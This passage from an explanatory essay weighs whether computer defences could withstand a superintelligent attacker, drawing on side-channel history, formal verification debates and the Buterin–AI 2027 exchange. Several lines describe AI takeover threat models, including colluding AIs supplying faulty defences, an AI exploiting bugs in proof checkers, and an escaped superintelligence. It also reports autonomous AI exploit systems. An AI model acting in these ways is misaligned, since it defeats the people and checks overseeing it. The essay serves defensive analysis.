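The 5% is only an illustration, and the real figure would be difficult to measure. About 60 independent attempts without a success would show, with 95% confidence, that attackers like those in the test succeed less than 5% of the time, but they would show little about an attacker who knows something the testers don't.

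### Designing for attacks nobody has imagined

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks, including strange ones, and blocking each of them, from security mindset, which also means defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. An ordinarily paranoid programmer might hide the password file in a protected part of the disk. Somebody with security mindset would worry about relying on that protection. Storing only hashes of the passwords removes much of the need for it, because a thief who reads the file doesn't get the passwords directly.

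Tenex fits this distinction. Its three-second delay blocked the attack its designers had imagined, but the password check still depended on an assumption they hadn't noticed. Security mindset is no guarantee, though, because designers can question only the assumptions they notice. Hardly anyone writing a password check in 2010 would have asked whether reading memory could change its contents.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, thinks it is close to impossible for anyone short of a superintelligence to build a complicated system that would withstand a superintelligent attack. One reason is that an attack can combine steps that look harmless separately. For example, a program on an isolated server can leak data by varying the speed of a hard drive while a nearby microphone records the sound.

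One reply is that computer security looks worse than it is, because researchers earn money and attention for breaking systems but not for failing to break them, and that hardware attacks require demanding conditions. Another is that the absolute odds matter less than how much a given measure improves them, and that mathematical methods have already removed many errors. Delay may also be valuable in itself if AI is advancing quickly.

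Ruthenis and his critics disagree less than they seem to, because he is talking about complicated systems, while they mostly defend simple ones or argue for partial improvement. The record supports Ruthenis on complicated computers that run strangers' code, since human attackers have been enough to break them. The main remaining disagreement is whether the systems that matter most could be simple.

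### Whether AI would help defenders more than attackers

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive a superintelligence with bad goals. In his view, the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak treats intelligence roughly as an amount of computing power, and expects order to hold as long as defenders have more of it than attackers. He accepts that intelligence may help attackers more than defenders, but not infinitely more. He agrees that humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity.

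Barak expects well-behaved superintelligences to discover dangerous techniques first, which would give people time to prepare. The history of hardware flaws suggests that finding a flaw may be easier than fixing it. Nobody can update memory chips already in use, so a defender who discovered Rowhammer first would still have to replace them or slow them down, while an attacker could use the discovery immediately.

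He also ranks detection above prevention, and recalls Butler Lampson's remark that alarms protect houses better than locks. Detection works against attacks that leave evidence, such as Rowhammer's memory errors, but it works poorly against an eavesdropper with an antenna or a program that reads a cache.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more optimistic about computer security. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) responds to a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one version, kills everyone. Buterin grants that an attacker with exclusive use of a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs at first. But once such tools are openly available, he expects developers to run them before every release to find the bugs themselves. He argues that if millions of copies of a superintelligent AI still couldn't write code without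 critical flaws, superintelligence must be weaker than the scenario assumes.

Buterin's evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. Even if the trend is accurate, it doesn't count failures in code that meets its specification. The PIN lock does, for example, and a timing attack still opens it. Buterin partly answers this by calling for hardware that people can verify, and for manufacturing designed around that verification.

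An article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reports a later, more qualified version of Buterin's view. It notes that attackers have broken formally proven protocols by doing things the proofs' authors hadn't anticipated. He now hopes for a small, hardened core surrounded by less reliable programs in sandboxes. This design depends on the sandboxes containing those programs, and Spectre and Rowhammer both got through sandboxes that ran on the same machine as the secrets. It would be much safer if the core had its own computer.

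Several commenters on Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubted that anyone would build the defences in time. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before that problem appeared. Abram Demski pointed out that if all the best AIs were working together against humanity, they could supply defences that didn't work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of AI 2027, thought that even a six-month lead would probably be too much for defenders to overcome. Tom Davidson disagreed because he thought an AI takeover would take years, as would producing the physical equipment needed to resist one.

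Yudkowsky's doubt fits the history of timing attacks. Seven years after Kocher described blinding as a defence, common applications still left it turned off in OpenSSL. Buterin himself considers defence unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Much of the dispute is therefore about how evenly AI capabilities will spread, and past attacks on computers offer little evidence about that.

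### Proof against a superintelligence

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro propose building AI that provably meets requirements set by humans. They call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, and they expect advanced AI to make the proofs feasible soon. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark said that trying to prevent harm isn't enough against a superintelligent adversary. He wants harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, since no amount of intelligence would get around those.

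*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. For the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the lander's software, but they proved nothing about its transistors or the landing itself. According to the essay, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Eliminating every software failure would therefore cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

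The essay also argues that many of the proposed guarantees would require impossible simulations. Proving that a strand of DNA is harmless, for example, could mean simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022, simulating one minimal cell for 20 minutes was near the limit of what researchers could do.

One reply is that this is a straw man. Supporters of the approach had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain known pathogens, or a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Narrowing the goal answers the objection about simulating bodies. It helps less with side channels, because the Tenex attack and Rowhammer let attackers log in without the right credentials. A proof about the login program would have to cover the memory chip too, and physicists still can't fully explain why hammered cells flip.

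An AI used to write the proofs could also exploit bugs in the software that checks them. Ruthenis, arguing that humans couldn't safely strike a deal with a hostile superintelligence, wrote that any tools it gave them for verifying the deal would exploit such bugs. Defenders could reduce this risk by writing a very small checker, reading all of it, and comparing its results with those of separately written checkers. They would still have to make sure that the theorem described what they wanted and that its assumptions matched the machine.

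### Defences that depend least on foresight

Some measures block attacks that nobody has thought of by removing something many different attacks need. The table applies six such measures to past cases, assuming the defender knew nothing about the attack in advance.

| Defence | Would have stopped or limited | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| No hardware shared with strangers | cache attacks, Meltdown, most uses of Spectre and Rowhammer | timing over a network |
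| Physical separation | power analysis, most eavesdropping on sound and radio | compiler backdoors |
| Simplicity | Spectre, on a chip that doesn't speculate | power analysis of smartcards |
| Diversity | Thompson's compiler, faults in one of several machines | KRACK, which came from a shared standard |
| Wide margins | attacks that need many measurements | keys read from a single power trace |
| Fast repair | later attacks on the same software flaw | the first attack, and flaws in chips already sold |

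Distance protects against many kinds of emissions. In open space, moving an eavesdropper from one metre to 100 metres away cuts the received power by a factor of 10,000. To compensate by averaging, with the same antenna and background noise, the eavesdropper would need 10,000 times as many recordings, so an hour of listening would become about 14 months. The defender doesn't need to know which component is radiating. The calculation doesn't hold if a cable carries the signal further.

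Wide safety margins work because many attacks depend on combining many small measurements. Brumley and Boneh needed about 1.4 million queries to extract a key. A server that replaced its key after every 10,000 uses would have limited them to less than 1% of those queries per key, even if its owner did not know about timing attacks. But margins shrink as technology changes. The most vulnerable DDR3 module needed about 30 times as many row openings to flip a bit as one later kind of memory does, so a safety factor of ten would not have lasted.

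Diversity helps only if the alternatives differ in the part that fails. Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm because they all use speculative execution, so buying from all three would not have protected against it. A slower processor without speculative execution would be a better choice for a second machine than another fast one.

Of the available defenses, fast repair depends least on predicting attacks, but AI is making it harder to achieve. Experts told Reuters that exploits that used to take weeks or months can now take hours. Attackers can also learn from a patch where the flaw was. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Google phát hiện cuộc tấn công hoàn toàn tự động bằng AI* describes a system that Google found on an attacker's server. Without a human operator, the system compares code from before and after a security update, writes an exploit, and attacks sites that haven't installed the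 update. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that government-backed groups and criminals are increasingly adopting systems of several AI agents.

The PHP repair shows how little time defenders can have. Developers and researchers worked in secret for weeks, changed nearly 200 files, and planned to release the fix on 22 October. Details leaked on 20 October, so they released it the next day, and some operators took their sites offline until they could install it. Barak points out that finding flaws faster is useful only if there is already a way to deliver signed updates. He also notes that people are slow to adopt better practices. Many systems still used MD5 in 2020, 16 years after practical attacks appeared.

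Repair also works only if the defender survives the first attack. Website operators usually do, but a superintelligence that escaped or seized control might not give anyone a chance to fix the flaw. For systems where one failure would be final, separation, simplicity and wide margins matter more than repair. But they are expensive, because they mean giving up some of the hardware sharing that keeps cloud computing cheap and the speculative execution that makes processors fast. An operator could afford them for a few critical machines, but they would be much harder to apply to the large clusters of connected processors that run AI systems.
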